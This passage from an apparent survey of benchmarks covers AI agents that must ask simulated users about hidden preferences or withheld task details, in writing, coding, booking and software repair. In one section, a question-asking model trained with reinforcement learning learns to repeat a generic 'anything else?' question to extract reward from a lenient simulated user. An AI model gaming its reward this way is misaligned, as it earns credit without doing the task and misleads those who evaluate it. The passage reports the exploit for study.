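| "Do you need to talk without being overheard?" | Probably yes, a private room | No specific requirements | Yes, a private room |
| "Is there anything else I should know?" | The next detail, perhaps the private room | No specific requirements | "You decide for me" |

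Differences in scores between two benchmarks partly reflect their disclosure rules. An agent that asks about being overheard shows a good understanding of the situation, but with the trigger table it would still recommend a restaurant with no private room. With the free prompt, an agent could collect every detail without that understanding, by repeatedly asking whether there is anything else.

Matching by meaning still leaves some problems. If the model fails to recognise a good question, the reply "You decide for me" is as untrue as ClarEval's standard reply. The restaurant example is also inconsistent. The private room is "required" in the list of details, but the simulated user has to reply "private room preferred", so an agent that asked the right question could reasonably treat the room as optional.

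On VagueBench, most agents seldom asked a question, so they seldom tested the rules. GPT-5.4 asked one in 1.6 percent of the requests with a blurred intent and 10.8 percent of those that also lacked details. The figures were 8.8 and 8.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 2.4 and 3.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two human annotators thought at least 96 percent of a sample of these requests called for a question. But the annotators saw the complete request next to the vague one, which makes any gap obvious.

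Some of the blurred requests are also easy to guess. "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" is almost certainly a request for a summary. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards covering the user's needs and penalises unsupported additions, Qwen3.5-27B's answers scored 0.58 for complete requests, 0.49 when the intent was blurred and 0.38 when details were missing too. Answering without asking is therefore a much bigger mistake when details are also missing than when only the intent is blurred.

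Telling the model to ask questions has limited benefit. When prompted this way, Qwen3.5-27B asked about 38.4 and 47.2 percent of the two kinds of vague request, but also about 42.8 percent of the complete ones. Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on conversations with their simulated user, after which it asked about 88.4 and 91.2 percent of the vague requests and only 5.2 percent of the complete ones. They caution that these gains are probably an upper bound, since real users give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

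### "Anything else?"

The disclosure rule matters even more in training, where an agent can learn to exploit the simulated user, as the bigram policy did in 2005. Deng and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a τ-bench agent. This "clarifier" reads the conversation after each tool call and can ask the customer one question before the agent continues.

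Its reward measures how much an answer helps to predict what the customer wants. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *Q* the question, *A* the answer, and *G* the customer's full goal, written out as a text of *L* tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward is

*R* = (1/*L*) · [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)]

where *P* is the probability that the model itself assigns to the text of the goal. In one conversation a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card that she hasn't mentioned yet. If the clarifier asks her to confirm the exchange, she only repeats what she has said, and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how she wants to pay, she names the gift card, and the reward is 0.65. Staying silent earns exactly zero, so a useless question is slightly worse than none.

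The reward depends on the simulated user giving information only in response to specific questions. In preliminary runs, the customer with the "gradually" prompt responded to questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its goal. The clarifier quickly learned to ask such questions repeatedly, which earned high rewards without requiring any understanding of the task.

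Deng and colleagues addressed this with a stricter prompt for training. The customer now answers a vague or generic question with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the clarifier to be more specific. It gives information only if the question is directly relevant to the current step. In tests with the original, more generous customer, the clarifier trained this way raised the average success rate of five agents, including DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, and asked an average of 1.2 questions per task.

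The exploit was observed in early runs and reported without figures, and the experiments include no clarifier trained to completion on the generous customer, so it isn't known how much of the improvement is due to the stricter prompt. The remedy also goes a little too far. A good waiter or accountant asks whether there is anything else, and a customer who still has a wish will usually mention it, but the strict customer denies having one. The question was an exploit because the clarifier could repeat it without limit and benefit each time.

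### A limited number of questions

Limiting the number of questions also discourages empty ones. M R and colleagues test an agent that must recover between 1 and 15 hidden details of a picture in each task. In one condition, the agent must ask exactly as many questions as there are hidden details. In another, it can ask up to twice that many and decides when to stop. They instruct the simulated user to give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions, so the agent misses a chance to learn a detail each time it wastes a question.

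With one question per hidden detail, Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7 percent of the details before training and 78.2 percent afterwards. Without questions it recovered 14.8 percent before and 13.6 percent after, so training had improved its questions and not its guesses. The trained agent was worse at choosing when to stop, and when that choice was left to it, it asked fewer questions and recovered fewer details.

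Some of the simulated users were also impatient. Each had a random limit *p* on the number of questions it would answer, with

Pr(*p* ≤ *b*) = (*b*/*B*)^1.5

where *B* is the budget. With a budget of six, for example, the chance that the user gives up after three questions or fewer is 35 percent. One might expect an agent trained with impatient users to learn to ask the important questions first. But when both agents faced impatient users with one question per detail, it recovered 65.9 percent, and the agent trained with patient users recovered 69.1 percent.

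M R and colleagues checked whether the simulated user followed its rules. A judge examined 667 of its answers to the agent trained with patient users and classed only 1 percent of the details it revealed as volunteered. But 31 percent of the answers contained two or more hidden details, although the simulated user had been told to give one at a time. In most of these cases, the agent had asked about a topic, such as the sign in the picture, rather than a particular property of it. Training had also made the questions at least 20 words longer on average. Part of the gain therefore comes from fitting more into each question, which a question budget does not prevent. The judge was the same model as the simulated user, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so it may have overlooked some of the simulated user's lapses.

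The trial with 76 people is useful because people follow no disclosure rule. Over 456 rounds, they answered 2.8 questions per round from the trained agent and 4.9 from the untrained one, and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. Their answers to the trained agent were about 17 words longer. The resulting descriptions moved closer to the reference by 0.035 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.018 for the untrained agent. These differences are small, but they make it unlikely that the agent had only learned the quirks of its simulated user.

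Experimenters can also keep the disclosure rule simple and penalize bad questions in the score. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as booking the user's "usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find some of the missing details in a record of the user's past activity. Only the simulated user knows the rest, and it answers only what the agent asks. One score is the share of these private details that the agent obtains. A second is the share of its requests that obtain a new private detail, which falls whenever the agent repeats itself, asks for something irrelevant or asks for something it could have looked up.

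Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven agents tested, completing 47.7 percent of the tasks. It obtained about 44 percent of the private details, and 66 percent of its requests were useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro made useful requests 77 percent of the time but obtained only 24 percent of the details. When Ning and colleagues added a separate phase for asking questions, agents could obtain more details and complete more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary.

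## Hidden preferences in writing, coding and design, 2024–2026

Unit tests can check whether an agent charged the right gift card, but not whether a summary is playful enough. To test agents on matters of taste, experimenters need another way to specify what the simulated user wants and measure how close the agent came to it. Since 2024 they have defined the hidden preference with a short description of a style, a finished piece of work for the agent to recreate, a list of options with the right ones marked, or a checklist. These methods differ in how reliably they can be scored and in how many good answers they accept.

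### A taste written as a phrase

People who dislike a writing assistant's draft often just correct it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a test called PRELUDE in which an agent can learn from such corrections. The agent summarises documents or writes emails from notes, and the simulated user has a different taste for each kind of document, with five for summaries and four for emails. Summaries of Wikipedia pages should be brief bullet points, and summaries of news articles should be playful stories for young children. Emails about a personal problem should be short and informal, while emails that summarise a paper need a professional greeting and closing. The documents aren't labelled by kind, so the agent must also work out which taste applies.

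GPT-4 plays the user in two stages. It first decides whether the agent's draft satisfies the planted taste, and rewrites the draft only if it doesn't. Gao and colleagues separated the two stages because GPT-4 always changed something when they asked it to edit directly, even if the draft was already right. If the agent writes *y*ₜ in round *t* and the user turns it into *y*ₜ′, the agent pays a cost

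*c*ₜ = Δ(*y*ₜ, *y*ₜ′)

where Δ is the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to get from one text to the other. The agent's score is the sum of these costs over 200 rounds, so lower is better.

Gao and colleagues also proposed CIPHER, a method for this test that leaves the language model unchanged. After each substantial edit, CIPHER prompts the model to infer what preference would explain the changes, and stores the answer with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it retrieves the most similar earlier ones, merges their stored preferences into one description and adds that to the agent's prompt. If the user changed little or nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it just used, because a model prompted to explain a missing edit will infer that the user has no preference.

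The table gives the total cost in tokens, averaged over three runs. Every agent used GPT-4, so the figures are now of historical interest.

| Agent | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, using five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
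| Agent that knows the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

In the last row, knowing the preference removes most of the editing, as it should in a sound test. CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. Using a single description for everything meant summaries needed more editing than with no learning at all, probably because a strong style in the wrong place takes more work to undo than a neutral one.

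Three people also edited 20 texts in GPT-4's place, following the planted preferences. They left 60 percent of CIPHER's texts unchanged, and 76.7 percent of those from the agent that knew the preference. This small check suggests that people and GPT-4 apply a given preference in roughly similar ways. It can't show whether anyone has such preferences, because the editors worked from the same descriptions as GPT-4.

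### Inferring a preference and writing well

PRELUDE also measures whether the agent has understood the user's preferences. An inferred description counts as correct if it is closer in meaning to the true preference than to the preference for any other kind of document. For emails, the version of CIPHER with the least accurate descriptions (36 percent correct) had the lowest edit cost of the four versions (8,391), while the version with the most accurate descriptions (49 percent) had the highest (12,634). With only three runs each, these differences could be chance, but they are no evidence that more accurate descriptions lead to fewer edits.

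In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) directly examined how the accuracy of an agent's knowledge of a user's preferences relates to the edit distance of its writing. They split each planted preference into its parts and gave agents every combination of those parts, from none to all. The correlation between the two measures was −0.43, where −1 would be a perfect link. They attribute the weakness of the correlation to the measures, the editing and the preferences themselves.

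Neither measure is precise. A description that captures half of a preference may be just as clearly the nearest match as one that captures all of it, and edit distance varies a lot even between texts written to the same preference. GPT-4 either accepts a draft or edits it, so a draft that meets 65 percent of the preference may go unedited, and the agent then has no reason to improve. If GPT-4 does edit the draft, the result also depends on how the agent worded it.

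Many of the planted preferences are hard to detect in a text. Some, such as "clear", describe what language models do anyway, and others, such as "skillful foreshadowing", are too vague to recognise. Four of the five preferences for summaries are for something brief, short or concise. An agent can therefore satisfy part of a preference without learning anything about the user.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a replacement, PLUME, with the same two tasks and the same kinds of document. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, writes its own version from scratch, and the agent learns by comparing that version with the agent's own attempt. Each kind of document belongs to a separate user whom the agent can identify, so the agent no longer has to guess which preferences apply. The new preferences all have the same number of parts, overlap as little as possible and go against the models' default behavior.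 For example, one requires paper reviews to be sharply critical.

A language-model judge rates how well the text shows each part of the preference, from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to +2 (clearly exhibits it). A separate rating measures how closely the agent's description of the preference matches the true one. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.73 on PLUME. On PRELUDE it was 0.42, no better than with the original measures, so improving the measures was not enough without also improving the preferences and changing the procedure.

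The stronger link has a drawback, because both ratings now come from a language model. If the judge misinterprets "sharply critical", it may make the same mistake in both. Edit distance would be more objective, but on PLUME it was almost unrelated to the quality of the description (−0.11), which is unsurprising when the two texts being compared were written independently.

Even on PLUME, agents could write well without describing the preference well. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested their own method, PROSE. It keeps revising its description of the preference until the agent's text resembles the user's, and drops any part of the description that the user's other texts don't support. The table shows averages over four models from 2024: Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

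| Agent | Rating of description | Rating of text (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| CIPHER, using one past document | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| PROSE | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| User's earlier texts shown as examples | none written | 1.37 |
| PROSE and examples together | 1.37 | 1.49 |
| Agent that knows the true preference | 3.87 | 1.83 |

PROSE's texts were much better than CIPHER's, although its descriptions were hardly more accurate. About two-thirds of the improvement came from better prompts, since a version of CIPHER that used PROSE's prompts scored 0.74. An agent given only examples beat both methods on average, although it never put the preference into words. A written description is still useful to a user who wants to read or correct it. But a test that checked only whether the agent could state a planted phrase would miss much of what makes the writing suit the user.

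Users' edits are also an imperfect guide to what they want. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, which reuses PRELUDE's two tasks to train models, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that people may improve a draft only partly. The edited text is then evidence that the user prefers it to the draft, but it may still be far from what the user wanted. The paper therefore combines training methods that treat the edited text as an answer to imitate, as the better of two versions, or only as a measure of how much editing the draft needed.

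### A finished program or web page

Experimenters can give a simulated user a finished product instead of a description of its tastes. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, in which the simulated user has a reference program or web page that the agent has to recreate from a short description.

In the programming tasks, the agent writes a Python function of up to 50 lines. It is given the function's name, inputs and general purpose, but not details such as how to treat unusual cases. The simulated user can read the reference program and answers the agent's questions in plain language, without writing code. After at most ten rounds of conversation, the function must pass all ten hidden unit tests.

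For the design tasks, the agent builds a web page of about 100 lines without knowing its intended layout or colours. It can submit a draft in every round, and the simulated user describes how the draft differs from the reference page. For the final score, an image model called CLIP turns an image of each page into a list of numbers. The score measures how closely the two lists match, with 100 for a perfect match.

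Zhou and colleagues tested agents on 1,000 programming tasks and 500 design tasks, with and without the conversation. All the models date from 2024.

| Agent | Programs correct, no conversation | Programs correct, with conversation | Page similarity, no conversation | Page similarity, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 22.4% | 63.1 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.8% | 35.0% | 61.8 | 73.7 |
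| o1-mini | 13.1% | 30.3% | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 40.4% | 68.6 | 78.1 |

The conversation more than doubled every model's success at programming. Zhou and colleagues did not give the agents the full details at the start, so these figures don't show how many of the remaining failures come from poor questions and how many from poor programming. The design scores are harder to interpret because even a page built from the short description alone scores between 62 and 70.

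Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the product, but they argue that assuming a finished reference is reasonable and makes the test much more reliable. A simulated user that can see the reference can answer questions faithfully, and the experimenters can score the result against it without human judges. Testing this way also takes few resources, which matters because they wanted more than 10,000 tasks for training.

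This defence is more convincing for programs than for web pages. The unit tests check what a function does, so the agent can write it in any way that works, but the image comparison penalises a page that looks different from the reference, even if a client would have liked it just as much. The feedback on designs is also unrealistic. A client with a general idea might say that a draft looks too dark, but could hardly list how it differs from a page that doesn't exist yet.

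The reference is also useful in training. SWEET-RL, the method that gives the paper its title, uses a second model, given the reference, to judge which of the agent's turns helped. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on programming tasks from 22.4 to 40.4 percent, level with GPT-4o. When the second model wasn't given the reference, the agent reached only 31.2 percent.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) also used finished references for writing, where they are harder to defend as ground truth. GPT-4o mini played a user whose goal came from one of 100 published articles. The score was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the agent's text shares with the original article. A different article on the same subject could be just as good and still score badly. The best version of Llama 3.1 8B that Wu and colleagues trained to work with users scored 38.5, compared with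 35.0 for the untrained model with a prompt to ask questions.

Their trial with 201 people had no reference article to compare the texts with. Participants chose a topic, noted rough ideas, wrote a text with an assistant over at least eight turns and rated the result. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and took 10.4 percent less time than those who used the untrained one. Ratings let people apply their own standards, which comparison with a planted article does not allow. But the 2009 trials with goal cards had shown that satisfied users often overlook what is missing.

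### A list with three right answers

Travel bookings are a simpler case, because the experimenters can list all the options in advance. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on trips that combine flights, hotels, apartments, hire cars and restaurants. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, has definite preferences but only hints at them. If it wants a direct flight, for example, it says its schedule is tight and it would like to spend little time in transit. It hints at a preference when the agent asks about it, or after three turns without a useful question.

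For each part of the trip, the agent chooses from 18 options. Three meet all of the user's preferences. The cheapest of these earns 1 point, and the other two earn 0.8 each. The remaining 15 earn nothing, because ten violate a preference and five are irrelevant or absurd, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours.

Qian and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. With one choice for each part of the trip, GPT-4o scored 0.329, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.317 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.307. Picking at random from the 18 options would average about 0.14, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Flash scored. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences through its own questions, though only 26 percent of them, and it used what it learned less effectively than GPT-4o did.

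Scores were much higher when agents could name several options and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710, mostly because it named more of the options on the list, even though it learned only 15 percent of the preferences, down from 27 percent. A fixed list makes scoring simple and allows more than one right answer, but it also lets agents raise their scores by guessing, which they can't do in the same way when writing an essay or a program.

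### Preferences that last beyond one session

*π-Bench* (May 2026) tests agents with five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each works with the agent in 20 sessions that share the same files. Some of the 524 hidden intents carry over between sessions, since people who use the same assistant every day expect it to remember what they like.

In one session, for example, the researcher asked for a week of meals at 20 to 30 yuan each. In an earlier session about building muscle, the researcher had given their height and weight and said they liked tables and back-up options. DeepSeek V3.2 used none of this in its first answer. The researcher had to supply four of the seven hidden intents, including the body measurements and the wish for a substitute for every meal.

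The simulated user keeps track of how each hidden intent is settled, and gives it one of three labels:

- **Completed:** the agent acts on it without hearing it from the user.
- **Inferred:** the agent asks a specific question about it, and the user answers.
- **Provided:** the agent does neither, and the user has to bring it up.

The proactivity score is the share of hidden intents that end as completed or inferred. A separate completeness score is the share of checklist items that the agent's work satisfies. Scripts check exact requirements, such as whether an order contains the right product, and a language model judges the rest. A passive agent can still score high on completeness because the user eventually provides whatever is missing. DeepSeek V3.2 satisfied 87.5 percent of the checklist for the meal plan, but its proactivity score was 43 percent.

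Across the 100 tasks, GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score of the nine models (67.0 percent) and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest completeness score (67.6 percent). Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6 percent on completeness but only 43.1 percent on proactivity, so it did reasonable work once the user had explained everything. Asking questions contributed little: depending on the model, 8 to 12 percent of the hidden intents ended as inferred, compared with 44 to 63 percent as completed.

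The "completed" label doesn't show why an agent did the right thing. An agent that always puts meal plans in a table gets the same credit as one that remembered the user likes tables. To measure how much memory contributed, the researchers removed the earlier sessions from groups of related tasks and ran only the last task in each. GPT-5.4's proactivity score fell from 78.5 to 64.9 percent. Across the three models in this experiment, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by 2.5. The earlier sessions helped, but agents got most of their credit without them, by using the files, asking questions or following habits that happened to suit the user.

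GPT-5.4 also plays the simulated user, assigns the labels and judges the open-ended checklist items. Three experts who reviewed 120 conversations disagreed with 1.5 percent of the labels and 2.7 percent of the checklist judgments. This makes careless labelling unlikely, but the simulated user could still make conversations easier for an agent built on the same model.

### How many good answers each test accepts

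The tests differ in what they treat as the truth about the user's wishes, and therefore in how much freedom they leave the agent.

| Test | What defines success | How the work is checked | Which answers can get full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRELUDE | A phrase describing a style | GPT-4 accepts or edits the draft | Any draft that GPT-4 accepts |
| PLUME | A phrase divided into parts | A judge rates each part | Any text that clearly shows every part |
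| ColBench, programs | A reference program | Ten unit tests | Any program that passes |
| ColBench, web pages | A reference page | Image similarity | Only a page that looks the same |
| CollabLLM, articles | A published article | Shared word sequences | Only the original wording |
| UserBench | A list of options | Comparison with the marked options | One option for each part of the trip, with two more close behind |
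| π-Bench | Hidden intents and a checklist | Scripts and a language model | Any work that satisfies every item |

A hidden preference stated as a phrase leaves the agent the most freedom, since there are many ways to write a playful summary. But a language model has to decide whether the summary is playful, and that judgment is uncertain even though the hidden preference is known. ColBench's unit tests give a definite result and still let the agent write the program its own way, which comparison with a reference page or article does not allow.

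How strict a checklist is depends on its items. A requirement to give the price of each meal leaves the choice of food open. In one of π-Bench's literature searches, by contrast, the checklist names the papers the agent must include, so an equally relevant paper that isn't on the list earns no credit.

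## Software tasks with details withheld, 2025–2026

Bug fixes suit experiments that withhold details, because any repair that works will pass the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks. Each includes an issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, the project's code at the time, and tests for the repair. Human annotators had already removed issues with too little detail or faulty tests.

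For Ambig-SWE, which first appeared in February 2025, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o replace each of these complete issues with a summary that conveys the general problem but leaves out enough that a coding agent should not be able to solve it. On average, a summary keeps 18 percent of the issue's words. GPT-4o also plays the simulated user, who has the original issue, the developers' discussion of it and a list of the files that need changing. It answers questions that relate directly to this material and otherwise replies that it doesn't have the information.

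One issue concerns InheritDocstrings, which passes documentation on to derived code but fails for one kind of component. Llama 3.1 70B asked the simulated user whether there were known workarounds and got no new information. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where the code was, and the simulated user named the file.

### What the questions recovered

Each agent worked with the full issue, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus questions. The table shows the results with questions for the four models in the paper's first version. All four date from 2024, and newer models have long since surpassed them. The success rates for DeepSeek-V2 and Llama are calculated from the three columns on file locations.

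| Agent | Issues solved with questions | Share of full-information result | Learned file locations | Solved when it did | Solved when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | 80% | 9% | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | 80% | 25% | 37% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | about 7% | 59% | 31% | 13% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 54% | 30% | 6% | 4% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 had the largest relative improvement, 74 percent, going from solving about 15 percent of issues without questions to 26.8 percent with them. A later version of the paper added two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its full-information performance, the best result in the study. However, its run without questions covered only 100 of the 500 issues, and the success rates Vijayvargiya and colleagues give for the two newer models (41.8 and 46 percent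 with questions) are inconsistent with their breakdown by file location.

In this comparison, the prompt told the agent that the user was withholding helpful details and required it to ask for them, in at most three rounds. Qwen 3 Coder often started coding without asking, so the experimenters gave it a separate first stage in which it could only ask questions. The figures of 80 and 89 percent therefore don't show whether the agents would have asked without the instruction.

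The file locations complicate the comparison with agents that had the full issue. Those agents did not get the list of files, but an agent that asked good questions could learn it. Few people who report a bug know which files a programmer will have to change. The locations mattered little for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which solved 38 percent of issues even without them. DeepSeek-V2 depended on them much more, although the issues where it asked may also have been easier.

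More information did not always lead to more solved issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the simulated user, measured by how far the answers changed the meaning of what the agent knew. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to look through the code first and ask only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked four questions per issue on average and got about as much information as Qwen 3 Coder, which asked six.

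### Noticing the gap

In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents ask questions when they have a choice. Each agent received either a full issue or a summary, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, and the strongest told the agent that its success depended on having all the details. An ideal agent would always ask questions when given a summary and never when given the full issue.

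| Agent | Neutral prompt: asked about summaries | Neutral prompt: asked about full issues | Strong prompt: asked about summaries | Strong prompt: asked about full issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
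| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, DeepSeek-V2 asked less, and Qwen 3 Coder did nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 asked about more of the summaries, but also about more of the full issues. Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked about more of the summaries and fewer of the full issues. These results are poor overall, because the summaries are so much shorter and vaguer than the full issues that an agent could nearly separate them by length. However, the test was strict in counting only questions from the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code first and asked later got no credit.

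Newer models still have this problem. *CONTRA* (October 2026) tests agents built on models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and finds that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one agent to detect missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4 percent of the issues in an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, significantly more than a single agent.

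### Vague by nature or by design

Many GitHub issues are naturally vague, but they have no verified complete version. Without one, the experimenters could not tell the simulated user what to answer, and the project's tests might require behaviour that the reporter never had in mind. Summarizing a verified issue avoids both problems because the complete original is still available.

The drawback is that the summaries differ from what people write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give three examples of vague issues written by people. A report about the web framework Django leaves gaps but names the functions and command involved and links to an earlier discussion. A request to the documentation tool Sphinx starts "It would be nice if" and describes the wish in terms of a specific Python feature. The third asks the mathematics library SymPy for a way to print one kind of function, with no further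 detail, and is about as bare as a GPT-4o summary. People who write vague issues often include a function name or error message that an agent can search for, whereas GPT-4o had instructions to remove the important details. Performance may therefore drop more on the summaries than on typical vague issues.

The same first author later tried to imitate natural gaps more closely. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted the information missing from 112 SWE-bench issues, all marked by expert annotators as badly underspecified, into six categories. Implementation details were missing from 37 percent of the issues, external references from 15 percent, steps to reproduce the problem from 12 percent and software versions from 3 percent. The figures for the other two categories, error information and expected behaviour, are 65 and 33 percent, but the paper's table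 and text assign them in opposite ways.

They then had GPT-5 rewrite complete issues with one to three of these categories removed. On 700 such variants, an agent using the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7 percent, down from 43.8 percent with the full issues. Removing error information seemed to lower the solve rate most, though the uncertainty ranges for the categories overlap. Removing whole categories is closer to how a hurried person writes than summarising everything is. But it reproduces only the kinds of gap people leave, because the experimenters chose at random which categories to remove.

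Real users also differ from simulated ones in what they can answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig count a question as answerable if the full issue contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. By this measure, only 37 percent of GPT-5's questions were answerable. They trained a small model to ask fewer and more relevant questions. On 250 issues, the agent solved 36.8 percent with the small model's questions (3.0 per issue) and 35.6 percent with GPT-5's (5.1 per issue). It solved 22.4 percent with no questions and 41.6 percent with the full issue, so the small model's questions recovered 75 percent of the loss from shortening the issue, and GPT-5's recovered 69 percent. But a person who has just run into a bug can run a command and paste in output that was never in the report. A simulated user with only the text of the issue can't, so questions that ask for such output seem less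 useful than they would be with a real user.

Two weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified affect every variant built from it, including *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which replaces the issue with a user's opening message and lets the agent write to a simulated user at any point. First, the issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Given only a summary of an issue about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder assumed a rule based on its memory of internet standards, and its fix was correct. In a 2026 post that Trinh and colleagues cite, OpenAI said it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Second, the tests are too lenient. For *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which rejected 19.78 percent of the 11,041 patches from leading agents that the original tests had accepted. Both weaknesses can make missing details look less important than they are, because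 an agent may remember the answer, or guess it wrongly and still pass.

Benchmarks such as SWE-Interact take a different route and build their users from recorded coding sessions.

### Choosing what to remove

LHAW, which the data company Scale AI released in February 2026, removes details systematically and extends the approach to tasks beyond coding. Pu and colleagues applied it to three benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of code repairs; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of online tools and services.

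The process starts with a model, Gemini 3 Flash, that splits a complete task into small pieces of information. Each piece belongs to the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. The model scores each piece for criticality (whether a wrong value would make the task fail) and guessability (whether an agent could recover it if it were missing). Both scores can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combine into a priority:

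priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess the right one. An input file that the agent might find by listing a folder scores 0.5. A detail with an obvious default scores 0, even if it is critical.

LHAW can then delete a piece of the instructions or replace it with vague or generic words. In one office task, the agent must colour the header cells of a spreadsheet sky blue (#87CEEB) and centre all values horizontally. The vague version replaces the colour with "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version replaces it with "an appropriate color". The version with deletions contains only a request to change the colour.

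Gemini 3 Flash was tested on 233 candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany, with three attempts at each. It succeeded at least once on 29.6 percent of tasks when details were deleted, 27.5 percent when they were replaced with generic words and 19.2 percent when they were replaced with vague ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that phrases like "the file" lead agents to make confident assumptions, while a deletion can leave a visible gap. The spreadsheet example supports this, since deleting "horizontally centered" leaves the odd instruction to make sure all values "are in their cells". All 285 tasks in the released benchmark were made by deleting one or two pieces of information.

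A priority score is only a model's estimate, so LHAW has agents attempt each variant, usually three times, and classifies the variant by the results. In a payroll task, for example, LHAW deletes the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but most agents would still work out what to do because the request names an attendance file, a list of salary rates and a column called "Total Earnings".

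### Four classes, two of which overlap

Let *c* be the number of successful attempts and *S* the set of different end states, where an end state is the list of checks that an attempt passed and failed. Pu and colleagues define the classes as follows:

- **Outcome-critical:** *c* = 0. The agent always fails without the missing information.
- **Divergent:** *c* > 0 and |*S*| > 1. The outcome varies.
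- **Benign:** *c* > 0 and |*S*| = 1. The agent succeeds every time.
- **New task:** *c* = 0 and |*S*| = 1. The agent fails every time in the same way.

New tasks are those in which the deletion leaves a different but complete request, like the earlier example of listing all users instead of those between 18 and 34. LHAW discards them, but every new task also meets the definition of outcome-critical as written. Three identical failures could mean that the agents followed the request exactly, or that they all lacked the same file name.

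A language model separates new tasks from outcome-critical variants. It reads the shortened request and the agents' final messages, and calls the variant a new task only if all attempts reached the same answer and that answer completes the request as written. In TheAgentCompany, the model classed 18 of the 233 candidates with deletions as new tasks. The rule will miss new tasks that have several good answers. If three agents choose three different header colours, each has completed the shortened request but fails the check for #87CEEB, and the variant stays in the benchmark as outcome-critical because their answers differ.

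Some office tasks were also so hard that their variants could not be sorted reliably. Pu and colleagues accepted a task from SWE-bench Pro or MCP-Atlas only if every reference model solved the complete version at least once in three attempts. Full success on TheAgentCompany was so rare that they instead accepted tasks on which agents passed at least half the checks on average. They chose 13 tasks, 4 of which no reference model had fully solved. Under the definition of outcome-critical, any variant of those four is likely to qualify, whichever detail was deleted.

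The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants.

### Recovery and questions, by model

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 played a simulated user who knew the complete task and the deleted pieces. Agents could contact this user through a tool. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved at least once in three attempts, rounded to whole numbers.

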